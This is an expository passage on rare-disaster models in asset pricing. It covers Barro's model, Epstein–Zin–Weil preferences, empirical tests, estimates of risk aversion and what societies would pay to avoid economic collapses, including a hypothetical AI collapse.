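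The average historical loss of 29 percent is close to the 25 percent in the first row, but the historical results are much closer to those in the last row because the value of an extra unit of consumption rises more and more steeply as losses deepen. At γ = 4, a loss of 15 percent makes an extra unit about 1.9 times as valuable as usual, and a loss of 64 percent makes it about 60 times as valuable. A few very deep collapses therefore raise the average of (1−b)^(−γ) far above its value at the average loss.

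According to the formula, the largest of Barro's 60 collapses generate most of the disaster premium. At γ = 4, the ten collapses of 45 percent or more, all from World War II, generate about 85 percent of the premium, and Germany and Greece alone generate more than a third. Smaller collapses add little. When Barro lowered the threshold from 15 to 10 percent, the number of collapses rose from 60 to 81, but the premium rose by only 0.03 percentage points.

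If every disaster caused the average loss of 29 percent, the premium at γ = 4 would be 1.6 percent instead of 5.9 percent. According to Barro, disasters of a single size would have to be around 40 percent to produce the same premium as the historical mixture. This effective disaster size rises with γ, even for the same historical record, because a higher γ gives more weight to the deepest collapses.

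An estimate of γ from the equity premium therefore depends largely on what investors believe about losses of 45 percent or more, which is why Barro and Ursúa's estimate rose so sharply when they left out wars.

### Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences

With power utility, the model explains the equity premium, but it also implies that stocks become more expensive when disasters become more likely and cheaper when people expect faster growth. Barro considered both implications implausible. In the 2006 calibration, the price-earnings ratio is 9.7 without disasters, 19.6 with a yearly disaster probability of 1.7 percent, and 37.0 with 2.5 percent.

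Greater disaster risk has two opposing effects on share prices. It makes shares less attractive than bills, but it also makes people want to save more, including in shares. Which effect is stronger depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when interest rates change. If it is below 1, the desire to save has the larger effect and share prices rise. Under power utility the elasticity is always 1/γ, so γ = 4 makes it 0.25, and the model predicts that share prices rise with disaster risk. Tsai and Wachter cite contrary evidence from Berkman, Jacobsen and Lee, who found that world stock markets fell when the probability of a political crisis rose, and fell further for more severe crises.

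An elasticity above 1 would correct both predictions, but under power utility it would require a γ below 1. Even at γ = 1 the premium is only about 0.3 percent. Barro therefore switched to preferences developed by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin and by Philippe Weil, which allow the two quantities to differ. In one common form, the household's well-being W is

W(t) = [(1−β) × C(t)^(1−θ) + β × M(t)^(1−θ)]^(1/(1−θ))

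M(t) = (E[W(t+1)^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

where β = 1/(1+ρ) and 1/θ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. The second line replaces an uncertain future with M, the guaranteed level of future well-being that the household would consider equally good. Only risk aversion γ matters in that step. The first line then combines consumption today with M, and there only θ matters. If θ = γ, the two lines together reduce to power utility.

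The premium formula stays the same because consumption growth in this model has the same distribution every year, including the same chance of disaster and the same distribution of proportional losses, whatever happened the year before. Total well-being from tomorrow onwards therefore depends only on tomorrow's level of consumption. Barro shows that the household's condition for investing keeps its old form, with γ still the exponent on consumption, except that an adjusted discount rate ρ* replaces ρ. Changing the discount rate moves the returns on shares and bills by the same amount, so ρ* drops out of the premium just as ρ did.

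The elasticity does affect price levels. To see how, let h be the steady, certain growth rate that the household would consider as good as its actual, risky growth:

h = g* − ½γσ² − [p/(γ−1)] × [E(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1 − (γ−1) × E(b)]

Here g* is average growth with disasters included, about 2.0 percent. At γ = 4 the two deductions for risk bring h down to about 0.7 percent. Barro's results for the adjusted discount rate and for V, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend, then become

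ρ* = ρ − (γ−θ) × h

1/V = ρ − (1−θ) × h

More disaster risk lowers h, and the effect on share prices depends on θ. Under power utility with γ = θ = 4, the second equation is 1/V = ρ + 3h, so a lower h raises the share price. With θ = 0.5, it is 1/V = ρ − 0.5h, so a lower h reduces the price. In Barro's new baseline, introducing disasters reduces the price–dividend ratio from about 25 to 20.7, whereas in the 2006 version it doubled the equivalent ratio.

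Barro chose θ = 0.5, an elasticity of 2, based on a study by Jonathan Gruber that compared people who faced different tax rates on their savings. Estimates from national data on consumption and interest rates are usually well below 1. Barro argued that these are biased towards zero because interest rates often fall when people become more worried about the future, and the regressions do not separate this effect from people's response to interest rates. Average returns and the price–dividend ratio identify γ and ρ*, but not θ, because many combinations of ρ and θ produce the same ρ*. This makes risk aversion easier to estimate, since economists can infer γ from the premium without knowing the elasticity. Economists still combine these preferences with disaster risk, as in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026), which uses a γ of 3.78 and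 a typical disaster that reduces consumption by about a quarter.

The elasticity of intertemporal substitution affects the premium when disasters take time to unfold. Tsai and Wachter solved a version in which a disaster lowers consumption growth for a while and the loss builds up gradually, with risk aversion of γ = 4 and completely safe bills. Power utility, which implies an elasticity of 1/4, gives a premium of 0.06 percent on a claim to total consumption, the same as if disasters did not exist. An elasticity of 2 gives 2.7 percent. When the same losses arrive all at once, the premium is 7.2 percent at either elasticity.

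Under power utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption depends only on current consumption. When a slow disaster begins, consumption has not yet fallen, so an extra unit is worth no more than it was the day before, and shares that fall on the news do not fall at an especially bad time. With an elasticity of 2 and γ = 4, the household's valuation also responds to bad news about the future, so an extra unit becomes more valuable as soon as the disaster begins. Tsai and Wachter raise the premium to 6.9 percent by also assuming that dividends fall much more steeply than consumption. Their result weakens Constantinides's objection to the disaster theory, but only if one accepts both a high elasticity and a steep fall in dividends.

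## Tests against market data and rival estimates of risk aversion

The disaster models described so far imply a γ between about 3 and 6.4. These estimates assume that the equity premium is so large because investors fear disasters. If something else explains most of the premium, the estimates are too high, and a society that relied on them would pay too much to avoid a collapse. Economists have tested the assumption against interest rates, historical stock returns and option prices, with mixed results.

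### Interest rates

Mehra and Prescott's objection about nuclear war also applies to depressions. Americans probably thought another depression was quite likely just after World War II and less likely over time. If Rietz was right, they should have felt less need to save as the fear faded, and real interest rates should have risen. Mehra and Prescott saw no such rise.

Barro, by contrast, noted that expected real US interest rates were low during major wars, including World War II, when people had good reason to fear a disaster.

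The risk of government default may also hide part of the effect of disaster risk on government bill rates. *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?* (Wachter 2008) notes that when disaster becomes more likely, people worry more that the government will not repay in full, which raises the rate it has to promise. If bills default in 40 percent of disasters, as Barro assumed, the promised rate falls only 60 percent as far as the rate on a default-free asset would.

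This reply is only a partial answer. With Barro's historical disasters and γ = 4, Wachter's formula implies that raising the yearly disaster probability by one percentage point lowers the interest rate on a truly safe asset by about 3.6 points and the promised rate on bills by about 2.2 points. A change that large should be visible in the data. But nobody has an independent record of how likely people thought a depression or a nuclear war was in 1950 or 1960, so the test depends on guesses about those beliefs.

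### How likely the observed history would be

Economists usually estimate γ by giving every year in the record equal weight. If the record happens to contain fewer disasters than people had reason to expect, this method makes γ look too high, which was Rietz's point. Ghosh and Julliard (2012), in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, used a method that lets the weights differ. They gave each year t its own probability p(t) and chose the probabilities and γ together to maximize

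Σ log p(t), subject to Σ p(t) × G(t)^(−γ) × X(t) = 0

G(t) is consumption in year t divided by consumption the year before, and X(t) is the return on stocks minus the return on bills. The constraint is the household's condition for investing from Barro's model, applied to X(t). The method can give a year like 1931 a higher probability than its single appearance in the record would imply, but it penalizes weights that are far from equal.

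Even with this freedom, American data from 1929 to 2009 gave a γ of 28.5, with less than a 2 percent chance that the true value was 10 or lower. Data from 1890 to 2009, with a broader measure of consumption, gave 49.3. Estimates for seven other rich countries ran from 19 to 310. Ghosh and Julliard also simulated histories in which γ was below 10 and disasters happened, some of them drawn from Barro's distribution. An estimate as high as 28.5 came up only about 4 percent of the time.

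Reweighting the historical record cannot add disasters that are missing from it, and consumption fell by only 9.5 percent in the worst year of the American Depression. Ghosh and Julliard therefore replaced the four Depression years with disasters from a list of 58 episodes around the world in which both consumption and the stock market collapsed. To explain the equity premium, such disasters would still have to happen every 6 to 10 years, whereas Barro's count implies about one every 58 years.

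They then simulated histories as long as the real one, assuming that disasters were common enough to explain the equity premium at a low γ. The equity premium puzzle seldom appeared in these simulations, so if this explanation is right, the real record is an unlikely outcome.

The disaster explanation also made it harder to account for differences in returns between stocks. Shares in small companies, for example, have earned more on average than shares in large ones. Nearly all stocks fall in a crash, so giving crashes more weight makes the risks of different stocks look more alike.

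These results depend on Ghosh and Julliard's decisions to spread each disaster over the years it took and to keep power utility, under which a slow disaster adds almost nothing to the premium. They attribute the difference between their findings and earlier ones to the first decision. Their test is therefore strong evidence against Barro's 2006 model, in which the whole loss arrives at once, but weaker evidence against models with Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, such as the one Nakamura and colleagues used to get a γ of 6.4.

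### Option prices

A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. If that price is far below the current market price, the option pays only after a crash, so its cost shows what investors will pay for crash insurance. Option prices can therefore contain information about disasters that have never happened.

The difficulty is that the price of this insurance combines how likely a crash is with how badly people would need the money. In a power-utility model, a disaster of probability p that takes a fraction b of consumption affects prices as if its probability were roughly

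p* = p × (1−b)^(−γ)

With γ = 4, a 1 percent chance of losing half of consumption has the same effect on prices as a 16 percent chance would if people were indifferent to risk. Recovering p from option prices requires assumptions about γ and how closely stock returns follow consumption.

Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011), in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options*, made these assumptions and compared two descriptions of American consumption with the same average growth and overall variability. One resembles Barro's, with a 1 percent chance each year of a fall averaging about 25 percent. The other comes from options on the stock index.

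| | Based on past disasters | Based on option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden shocks per year | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Average effect of a shock on consumption | −26% | −0.6% |
| Chance per year of growth at least 3 standard deviations below average | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| Chance per year of growth at least 5 standard deviations below average | 0.79% | 0.02% |
| γ | 5.4 | 10.1 |

The two descriptions give similar probabilities for moderately bad years, but their probabilities differ by a factor of about 40 for years in which growth is five standard deviations, or roughly 17 percentage points, below average. Investors seem to fear crashes, since options that pay only in a crash cost more than they would if returns followed a normal distribution. But the crashes they pay to insure against look much milder than the ones in Barro's data. With these milder disasters, the risk aversion γ needed to explain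 the equity premium nearly doubles.

Option prices also suggest that the equity premium is a small part of what investors pay to avoid risk. Backus and colleagues calculated the highest average logarithmic return above the safe rate that any investment strategy could earn. It was about 0.04 a year in the disaster model and 0.76 in the model based on options. A disaster model that fits the equity premium may therefore leave much of the reward for bearing crash risk unexplained.

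The comparison assumes that the chance of disaster is the same every year. It also assumes power utility and a tight link between stock returns and consumption, both of which Backus and colleagues themselves questioned. *Looking for Risk* (Jung and Marin, 2026) shows that a common option-based measure can miss disaster risk almost entirely. In their model, a rise in disaster probability that adds one percentage point to the equity premium adds only a tenth of a point to the minimum premium calculated from options.

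### A disaster probability that changes over time

Barro's model also understates how much stock prices move. It holds the chance of disaster constant, which makes the price of a share a fixed multiple of its dividend, so prices can't move more than dividends do. According to Tsai and Wachter, American stock returns have had a standard deviation of 18 percent a year since World War II, compared with about 1.3 percent for consumption growth.

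Xavier Gabaix and Jessica Wachter addressed this by letting disaster risk vary. In Wachter's model, the yearly disaster probability λ follows

dλ = κ(λ̄ − λ)dt + σ_λ√λ dB

The first term pulls λ back at speed κ towards its long-run average λ̄, which Wachter sets at 3.55 percent. The second adds random shocks dB, scaled by the constant σ_λ. Because of the square root, the shocks are larger when λ is high, so the model produces long quiet periods and occasional spells in which disaster is quite likely.

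Wachter assumes that dividends fall by more than consumption in a disaster and sets the intertemporal elasticity of substitution to 1. With these assumptions, a rise in λ lowers share prices, so prices move whenever investors become more or less worried, even if no disaster follows.

The model also explains why stocks tend to do well after their prices have been low relative to dividends. Prices are low when λ is high. Investors then require a high return, and λ usually drifts back down. Consumption need not follow the same pattern unless a disaster occurs, which fits the finding that share prices predict consumption growth poorly.

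The equity premium is also higher when the probability of disaster varies over time. With Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, people are worse off as soon as a disaster becomes more likely. Shares lose value at the same time, so investors want compensation for this risk as well as for the risk of the disaster itself. A lower γ can then explain the same premium, and Wachter uses a γ of 3.

Gabaix's theory lets the probability of a disaster vary, but in his numerical results only the damage that a disaster would do to dividends changes over time.

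A changing probability of disaster also helps explain option prices. In Barro's model, stocks hardly move in normal years, so options that pay after a small fall are far too cheap compared with options that pay only after a crash. If investors' fears move stock prices every year, both kinds of option are valuable. Later models with a changing probability have matched option prices with disasters as large as those in the historical record.

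### The "dark matter" objection

A varying disaster probability explains more, but it adds another quantity that economists cannot observe. They can explain almost any movement in stock prices by saying that investors became more or less afraid of a disaster. Hui Chen, Winston Dou and Leonid Kogan are among those who have called such hidden risks "dark matter", because the main evidence for them is the prices they are supposed to explain.

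A long period without a disaster is a weak test of the model. Tsai and Wachter point out that 65 years without one would be a one-in-a-thousand event if the yearly chance of disaster were 10 percent. But such a period has a 52 percent chance if the yearly probability is 1 percent and a 14 percent chance if it is 3 percent. It would not be surprising in either case, yet the disaster premium is three times as large in the second.

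Several economists have responded by measuring disaster risk without using asset prices. Huang, Jin and Zhou, in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, used consumption records for 42 countries from 1833 to 2014, filling in with GDP where consumption figures were missing. Their model has an index y for each country and another for the world, which they convert into the probability of being in a disaster:

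p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

Without shocks, the index settles at −3.98, which corresponds to a disaster probability of 1.8 percent a year. Unexpected events can make it jump, and a disaster tends to keep it high the following year. A worldwide disaster nearly always raises the index of every country. Because of these jumps, the average country spends about 12 percent of its years in a disaster.

Huang and colleagues found that estimates from asset prices can be badly wrong. Wachter's method puts the probability of a disaster in the United States at 10.8 percent in 1982, higher than during World War II, while consumption data give about 2 percent. Barro and Liao (2016), in *Options-Pricing Formula with Disaster Risk*, developed a way to infer disaster probabilities from the prices of options that insure against a crash, and a later version of their work put the probability at about 42 percent in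 2008. Huang and colleagues' estimate rises only to about 4 percent, in 2009. They suspect that option prices reflected trouble in financial markets as well as fear of a collapse in consumption.

Their model matches an equity premium of 7.15 percent with a γ of 5.2, after allowing for corporate debt. The model includes slow declines and partial recoveries, with a little over half of the average loss eventually reversed, so its γ can be compared with the 6.4 that Nakamura and colleagues found. The γ is lower mainly because the disaster probability varies even when no disaster is under way. The model only partly solves the volatility puzzle, since the gap between stock and bill returns has a standard deviation of 10.6 percent in the model and about 25 percent in the data.

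Huang and colleagues also tested whether investors respond to the measured risk. For each year from 1920, they estimated the index using only data available by then. When the index was higher, stocks later earned more relative to bills, even in the decades after 1946, when there were far fewer disasters. A rise of one unit, or about 5.5 percentage points of probability, predicted an extra 0.9 percentage points of return the next year. This supports the theory because the index does not use stock prices. But the index explained at most about 3 percent of the variation in returns.

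In *Measuring Macroeconomic Tail Risk*, Marfè and Pénasse (2024) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They used a large set of other data to predict severe falls in consumption and GDP in 42 countries. Their estimates for 1900 to 2020 also move with asset prices and forecast stock returns.

Survey evidence is less favourable to the disaster models. Naebi (2026), in *Finance Research Letters*, used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists each quarter to assign probabilities to various rates of American GDP growth. Naebi used the probability they gave to very bad outcomes as a measure of investors' beliefs about disaster in the models of Barro, Gabaix and François Gourio. The implied equity premium rose in crises but averaged about 3.3 percent, roughly half the historical American figure.

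Naebi describes this as an upper-bound test, so a stricter definition of disaster would presumably lower the premium further. However, professional forecasters may not share stockholders' fears. In a 2016 survey of Americans by Choi and Robertson, which Huang and colleagues cite, 45 percent said concern about economic disasters was a very or extremely important factor in how much they invested in stocks. Barro's baseline premium in 2006 was only 3.6 percent before he allowed for corporate debt, so a figure of 3.3 percent is weaker evidence against the theory if it also leaves out borrowing.

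### Other explanations of the premium

The best-known rival is long-run growth risk, which Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed in 2004. In their model, the expected growth rate of consumption drifts up and down by small amounts, but each change lasts for years. With Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences and an elasticity above 1, news of slower future growth immediately hurts people and lowers share prices. This makes stocks risky even though consumption never collapses, and a γ of about 10 produces a realistic premium. The model also implies that share prices should predict consumption growth, but Tsai and Wachter note that they do not appear to. Barro and Jin (2016), in *Rare events and long-run risks*, combined this mechanism with disasters and needed a γ of 5.9.

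Habit formation offers a different account. John Campbell and John Cochrane suggested that people care about how far their consumption C exceeds a habit level X, which slowly follows past consumption. Relative risk aversion is then

γ × C / (C − X)

If γ is 2 and the habit is 94 percent of current consumption, risk aversion is 2 / 0.06, or about 33. It rises further in a recession, when consumption falls towards the habit, so people demand a high return on stocks even if a recession is the worst they face. Whether people's risk aversion really changes this much is an open question.

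Average consumption may also hide the risks that matter most to individual households. Constantinides and Darrell Duffie proposed that stocks are unattractive because they tend to fall when people are most likely to lose their jobs, a risk that nobody can fully insure against. Alon Brav, Constantinides and Christopher Geczy later found that the consumption of individual households was consistent with the equity premium at a γ between 2 and 4, without assuming national disasters.

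Some newer models assume that people give extra weight to bad outcomes. In Schreindorfer (2019), investors overweight disappointing results, and stocks follow consumption more closely in bad times than in good ones. This yields a realistic equity premium with low risk aversion and small shocks, and it fits option prices. Meyerheim's *Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles* keeps disasters but adds a separate aversion to the worst outcomes. If people do overweight such outcomes, fitting a standard disaster model overstates γ, because part of that tendency is counted as risk aversion.

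Disagreement between investors, by contrast, pushes the estimate of risk aversion up. In *Rare Disasters and Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Chen, Joslin and Tran (2010) model a market where optimists sell disaster insurance to pessimists. Because the equity premium rises steeply with the size of the loss, even a small amount of this trade sharply reduces the premium. Explaining the observed premium would then require more frequent disasters, larger disasters or a higher γ than in Barro's model.

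### Estimates from outside financial markets

Since γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, it should also affect how much people work. If someone's wage doubles and their hours stay the same, their consumption doubles too. Each hour of work then buys twice as much, but at γ = 4 each extra unit of consumption is worth a sixteenth as much, so another hour of work is worth an eighth of what it was. People with such preferences would cut their hours sharply after a raise.

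Raj Chetty's *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006) calculated the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, implied by 33 sets of estimates of how wages and income affect hours of work. The average was about 1. For γ to exceed 2, higher wages would have to reduce work by more than any of those studies found. Chetty also allowed for the possibility that people need to consume more when they work, which could otherwise distort the result.

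Happiness surveys give a similar estimate. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, compared reported happiness at different incomes in more than 50 countries and estimated γ at about 1.3.

These methods avoid the question of what investors fear, but most of the evidence comes from people in ordinary circumstances rather than people who have suddenly lost half of what they had. If the value of extra consumption rises faster once people struggle to afford necessities, a γ estimated from wages would understate the harm of a collapse. Power utility excludes this possibility because γ is the same at every level of consumption.

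### Risk aversion if disasters explain only part of the premium

The main estimates are as follows:

| Evidence | Source | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | Chetty | about 1, at most 2 |
| Reported happiness | Layard and colleagues | 1.3 |
| Premium, with household-level consumption | Brav and colleagues | 2 to 4 |
| Premium, with sudden disasters and a fitted size distribution | Barro and Jin, 2009 | about 3 |
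| Premium, with a varying disaster probability | Wachter | 3 |
| Premium, with sudden, permanent disasters | Barro | 3.5 to 4 |
| Premium, with slow disasters and a varying probability | Huang and colleagues | 5.2 |
| Premium, with disasters and long-run growth risk | Barro and Jin, 2016 | 5.9 |
| Premium, with slow disasters and partial recovery | Nakamura and colleagues | 6.4 |
| Premium, with long-run growth risk alone | Bansal and Yaron | about 10 |
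| Premium, with shocks based on option prices | Backus and colleagues | 10.1 |
| Stock returns, with years reweighted | Ghosh and Julliard | 28.5 to 49.3 |

Habit formation has no row because its risk aversion changes from year to year.

If disasters cause only part of the premium, the estimate of γ falls, but less than proportionally. In Barro's model with fully safe bills, γ must be about 3.6 for disasters to produce the whole premium of 4.3 percent on companies without debt. With the same formula and historical disasters, γ is about 2.8 if disasters account for half of that premium and about 2 if they account for a quarter. Because the premium rises steeply with γ, even a large error about its causes changes the estimate only moderately.

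Risk aversion has a larger effect on the price of a deep loss. To someone who has lost half their consumption, an extra unit is worth about 12 times its normal value at γ = 3.6, 7 times at γ = 2.8, 4 times at γ = 2 and only twice at Chetty's average of 1.

The estimates of 10 and above are a poor guide to valuing an AI collapse. With a γ of 10, an extra unit of consumption would be about a thousand times as valuable after consumption fell by half, but the models that need such a γ contain only small shocks to consumption or its growth, so they provide no evidence about how people value losses that deep. The lower estimates are harder to dismiss, so a calculation for AI should report results for a γ of 1 or 2 as well as for the values of 3 to 6 typical of disaster models.

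## Published estimates of what societies would pay to avoid disasters

Since the 1980s, economists have used consumption models to estimate how much societies would pay for stability. They started with ordinary recessions, and the first estimate was close to zero.

### The cost of ordinary fluctuations

In 1987 Robert Lucas, who devised the fruit-tree economy that Barro later used, asked how much consumption people would give up to be rid of booms and recessions. He compared two paths of consumption with the same average growth. One fluctuates around its trend, and the other follows the trend exactly. With power utility, the share of consumption people would pay to move to the smooth path is roughly

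½γσ²

where σ is the standard deviation of consumption around its trend. Lucas repeated the exercise in his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association. For the United States after World War II σ was about 0.032, so at γ = 1 the cost of fluctuations is 0.05 percent of consumption. At γ = 4 it is still only 0.2 percent. In the same address Lucas put the gain from cutting inflation from 10 percent to zero at 1 percent of income, which makes smoothing out recessions look like a poor use of economists' time.

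Barlevy (2005) reports that Lucas thought the true cost of business cycles was unlikely to exceed 0.1 percent, and surveys the many attempts to show that it is higher. For example, Barlevy (2004), in *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth*, argued that fluctuations slow growth itself, which would make them about a hundred times as costly as Lucas estimated. *The Welfare Costs of Business Cycles Unveiled* points out that governments already stabilize the economy, so the data show only the fluctuations that remain, and the benefit of existing policies has to be counted separately.

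Andrew Atkeson and Christopher Phelan made the objection that led to the disaster estimates. They argued that Lucas's model, like Mehra and Prescott's, cannot explain why stocks earn so much more than safe debt. If people cared as little about risks to their consumption as the model implies, they would not demand such a high return for holding stocks. Barro concluded from this that one should estimate the cost of uncertainty only in models that come close to matching the prices people pay to avoid it. This rules out some models, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are right, since a model can match the equity premium for the wrong reason.

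### Barro's formula

In Barro's 2009 model, willingness to pay follows from the price–dividend ratio V and the risk-adjusted growth rate h, which are related by 1/V = ρ − (1−θ)h. Here ρ is the discount rate and 1/θ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution.

The household is indifferent between its risky future and steady growth at rate h, so one can find its well-being W by adding up discounted consumption along the steady path. If output today is Y, then

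W^(1−θ) = ρ × ∫ e^(−ρt) × (Y × e^(ht))^(1−θ) dt = ρ × Y^(1−θ) / [ρ − (1−θ)h] = ρ × V × Y^(1−θ)

Now suppose the society gets rid of some risk. Its h rises, and V changes to V*. The most it would pay is the cut in output, from Y to Y*, that brings W back to where it started. Setting the two values of W equal gives

Y*/Y = (V/V*)^(1/(1−θ))

and willingness to pay is 1 − Y*/Y. The cut applies to every future year as well as to this one, because all later output grows from the lower starting level. With Barro's θ of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a policy that raises V by 1 percent is worth about 2 percent of output a year.

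At γ = 4, the risk of disaster lowers h by 0.017/3 × (4.05 − 1 − 0.87), or about 1.2 percentage points, where 4.05 is the average of (1−b)^(−3) over Barro's historical collapses. Removing that risk raises V from 20.7 to 23.7. Since (20.7/23.7)² is 0.76, the society would give up 24 percent of its output every year. The results for the different kinds of risk are:

| What the society removes | h | V | Willingness to pay |
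|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 20.7 | |
| Ordinary fluctuations | 0.8% | 20.9 | 1.6% |
| Disaster risk, with average growth held fixed | 1.9% | 23.7 | 24.0% |
| Disaster risk, with average growth allowed to rise | 2.4% | 25.2 | 32.5% |

The last two rows differ because disasters both make growth uncertain and lower its average by about half a percentage point a year. The 24.0 percent is what society would pay to remove only the uncertainty, while still losing the same amount on average. Preventing collapses also avoids the average loss, so 32.5 percent is the better figure for prevention, including the prevention of an AI collapse. When Barro let people save and invest, this figure rose to 35.7 percent, because removing disasters makes investment more attractive and the economy gains from the extra saving.

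Eliminating a danger that lowers output by half a percent a year on average is worth a third of all output in this model, in large part because losses are permanent and the damage from future disasters accumulates. By the same formula, an extra half a percentage point of growth with no change in risk would be worth about 10 percent of output. Permanence also explains why eliminating ordinary fluctuations is worth 1.6 percent of output in Barro's model and almost nothing in Lucas's. A bad year lowers consumption in every later year in Barro's economy, whereas consumption returns to trend in Lucas's. For small shocks, Barro's formula reduces to ½γσ² × V, which is Lucas's expression multiplied by about 21.

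The disaster figures assume that losses are permanent, which probably makes them too high. Nakamura and colleagues found that countries eventually recover about half of what they lose, and a society would pay less to avoid a loss if it expected to recover part of it. Barro's figures also leave out deaths and injuries, which has the opposite effect.

These detailed results come from the 2007 working paper. The abstract of the version Barro published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009 gives a rounder number, around 20 percent of GDP a year to avoid disasters, and about 1.5 percent to avoid ordinary fluctuations. The working paper's abstract has almost the same wording, so the rounder number does not reflect a new calculation. Both versions also use the same main inputs (the disaster probability, the historical disaster sizes, γ = 4 and an elasticity of 2), and the formula gives 24 percent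 with these inputs. The abstract's 20 percent is midway between the results for γ = 3.5 and γ = 4, the two values that fit the equity premium best.

The formula also covers small reductions in disaster risk, which are more realistic than eliminating it. Cutting the disaster probability by a tenth, from 1.70 to 1.53 percent a year, is worth roughly 2.6 percent of output with average growth held fixed and 3.6 percent otherwise. Barro suggested that some institutions may already be valuable because they reduce this risk. Central banks may do more good by containing financial crises than by smoothing ordinary recessions, and the main purpose of the European Union was arguably to make another war between France and Germany less likely. He had no estimate of how much either had lowered the risk, and he acknowledged that shared policies might create conflict. Willingness to pay is an upper limit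 on what a working policy would be worth and does not show that such a policy exists.

### How the estimate depends on risk aversion

Barro recalculated the results for lower values of γ, holding average growth fixed:

| γ | Equity premium in the model | Worth of removing disaster risk | Worth of removing ordinary fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9% | 24.0% | 1.65% |
| 3.5 | 3.9% | 16.1% | 1.30% |
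| 3 | 2.6% | 11.8% | 1.12% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 0.74% |

Lowering γ from 4 to 3, well within the range of reasonable estimates, halves the value of avoiding disasters. The figure for γ = 1 would be even lower, about 2.6 percent, if V stayed at 20.7. But Barro adjusted the discount rate in each row to keep the model's interest rates plausible, which raises V to 37 at γ = 1 and gives future losses more weight.

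The intertemporal elasticity of substitution makes much less difference. At γ = 4, lowering it from 4 to 1/4 reduces the value of removing disaster risk from 24.7 to 17.3 percent of output. This helps because economists disagree about the elasticity at least as much as about γ.

Barro thought one should disregard the lower rows because the model cannot explain the equity premium at those values. This reasoning holds only if disasters are the reason for the premium. If they explain little of it, 4.6 percent is as legitimate an estimate as 24 percent.

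Even if disasters explain the entire equity premium, matching the premium does not determine the value of preventing them. At γ = 3, the model can still produce a premium of 5.9 percent if disasters occur in 4.1 percent of years instead of 1.7 percent, and removing them is then worth 60 percent of output. Barro considered a probability that high unrealistic, and under his definition of a disaster it is. But these two versions of the model fit the same premium and differ by a factor of two and a half on what a society should pay, so the frequency of disasters has to be estimated from other evidence.

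### Inferring catastrophes from stock returns

Most of Barro's evidence on how often disasters happen comes from the two world wars and the Great Depression, and the catastrophes people worry about now, such as nuclear or biological terrorism, have almost no precedent. In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, Pindyck and Wang (2009) therefore tried to avoid relying on past catastrophes by asking what sort of shocks would explain how the American stock market behaved between 1947 and 2008, when no catastrophe happened.

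In their model output is proportional to a stock of capital that includes buildings and machines, people's skills, and assets such as patents and brands. The stock fluctuates continuously, with standard deviation σ. Sudden shocks also hit it λ times a year on average, and each destroys a random share. The chance that a given shock destroys at least a fraction L is

(1 − L)^α

This is the same kind of power law that Barro and Jin fitted to past collapses, and a high α again means large losses are very rare.

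Share prices in the model move one for one with the capital stock, so the pattern of stock returns reveals the pattern of shocks. Sudden losses make the distribution of returns lopsided, with more sharp falls than sharp rises (negative skewness), and they make extreme months more common than a normal distribution would allow (excess kurtosis). Pindyck and Wang measured the variance, skewness and excess kurtosis of monthly returns and solved for the three unknowns σ, λ and α. Dividing the equation for kurtosis by the one for skewness leaves a simple expression for α:

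α = 4 × |skewness| / (excess kurtosis × √variance)

On an annual basis, the three measurements were −0.1156, 0.1374 and 0.0211, which give α = 23.17, λ = 0.734 and σ = 0.1355. A shock arrives about every 1.4 years and destroys 4 percent of the capital stock on average. The equity premium of 6.6 percent in the data then implies γ = 3.07.

Pindyck and Wang defined willingness to pay as the highest permanent tax on consumption that people would accept in exchange for a limit on how much any one shock could destroy. Shocks would still come as often. Pindyck and Wang also calculated what insurance against losses above each limit would cost, although nobody would trade this insurance in the model because everyone suffers the same shocks.

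| Largest loss still possible | Average time between larger shocks, without the policy | Willingness to pay | Price of insurance against larger losses, relative to the expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 52.2% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 16 years | 15.9% | 1.7 |
| 15% | 59 years | 6.7% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 240 years | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| 25% | 1,070 years | 0.8% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 5,300 years | 0.2% | 3.5 |
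| 35% | 29,000 years | 0.1% | 4.4 |

Most of the 52 percent in the top row is what society would pay to end small, frequent shocks rather than catastrophes. These small shocks together destroy about 3 percent of the capital stock every year. For losses above 15 percent, Barro's original threshold for a disaster, the figure is about 7 percent. Eliminating even ordinary continuous fluctuations is worth 44 percent of consumption in this model, against 1.6 percent in Barro's, because Pindyck and Wang took σ from stock returns, and stocks are about seven times as volatile as consumption.

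Part of these values comes from the cost of installing new capital, which Barro's models leave out. A shock does more harm when rebuilding is more expensive. Pindyck and Wang also point out that without such costs, Barro's model with saving implies far more investment than consumption, whereas actual consumption is about three times investment.

In the last column of the table, the price of a risk rises with its severity entirely because of risk aversion.

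### Why the estimates differ for very large losses

Barro's count and Pindyck and Wang's calculation agree almost perfectly on how often a country loses at least 15 percent. For deeper losses they are nowhere near each other:

| Loss of at least | Barro's historical count | Pindyck and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | once in 58 years | once in 59 years |
| 30% | once in 146 years | once in 5,300 years |
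| 45% | once in 350 years | once in 1.4 million years |

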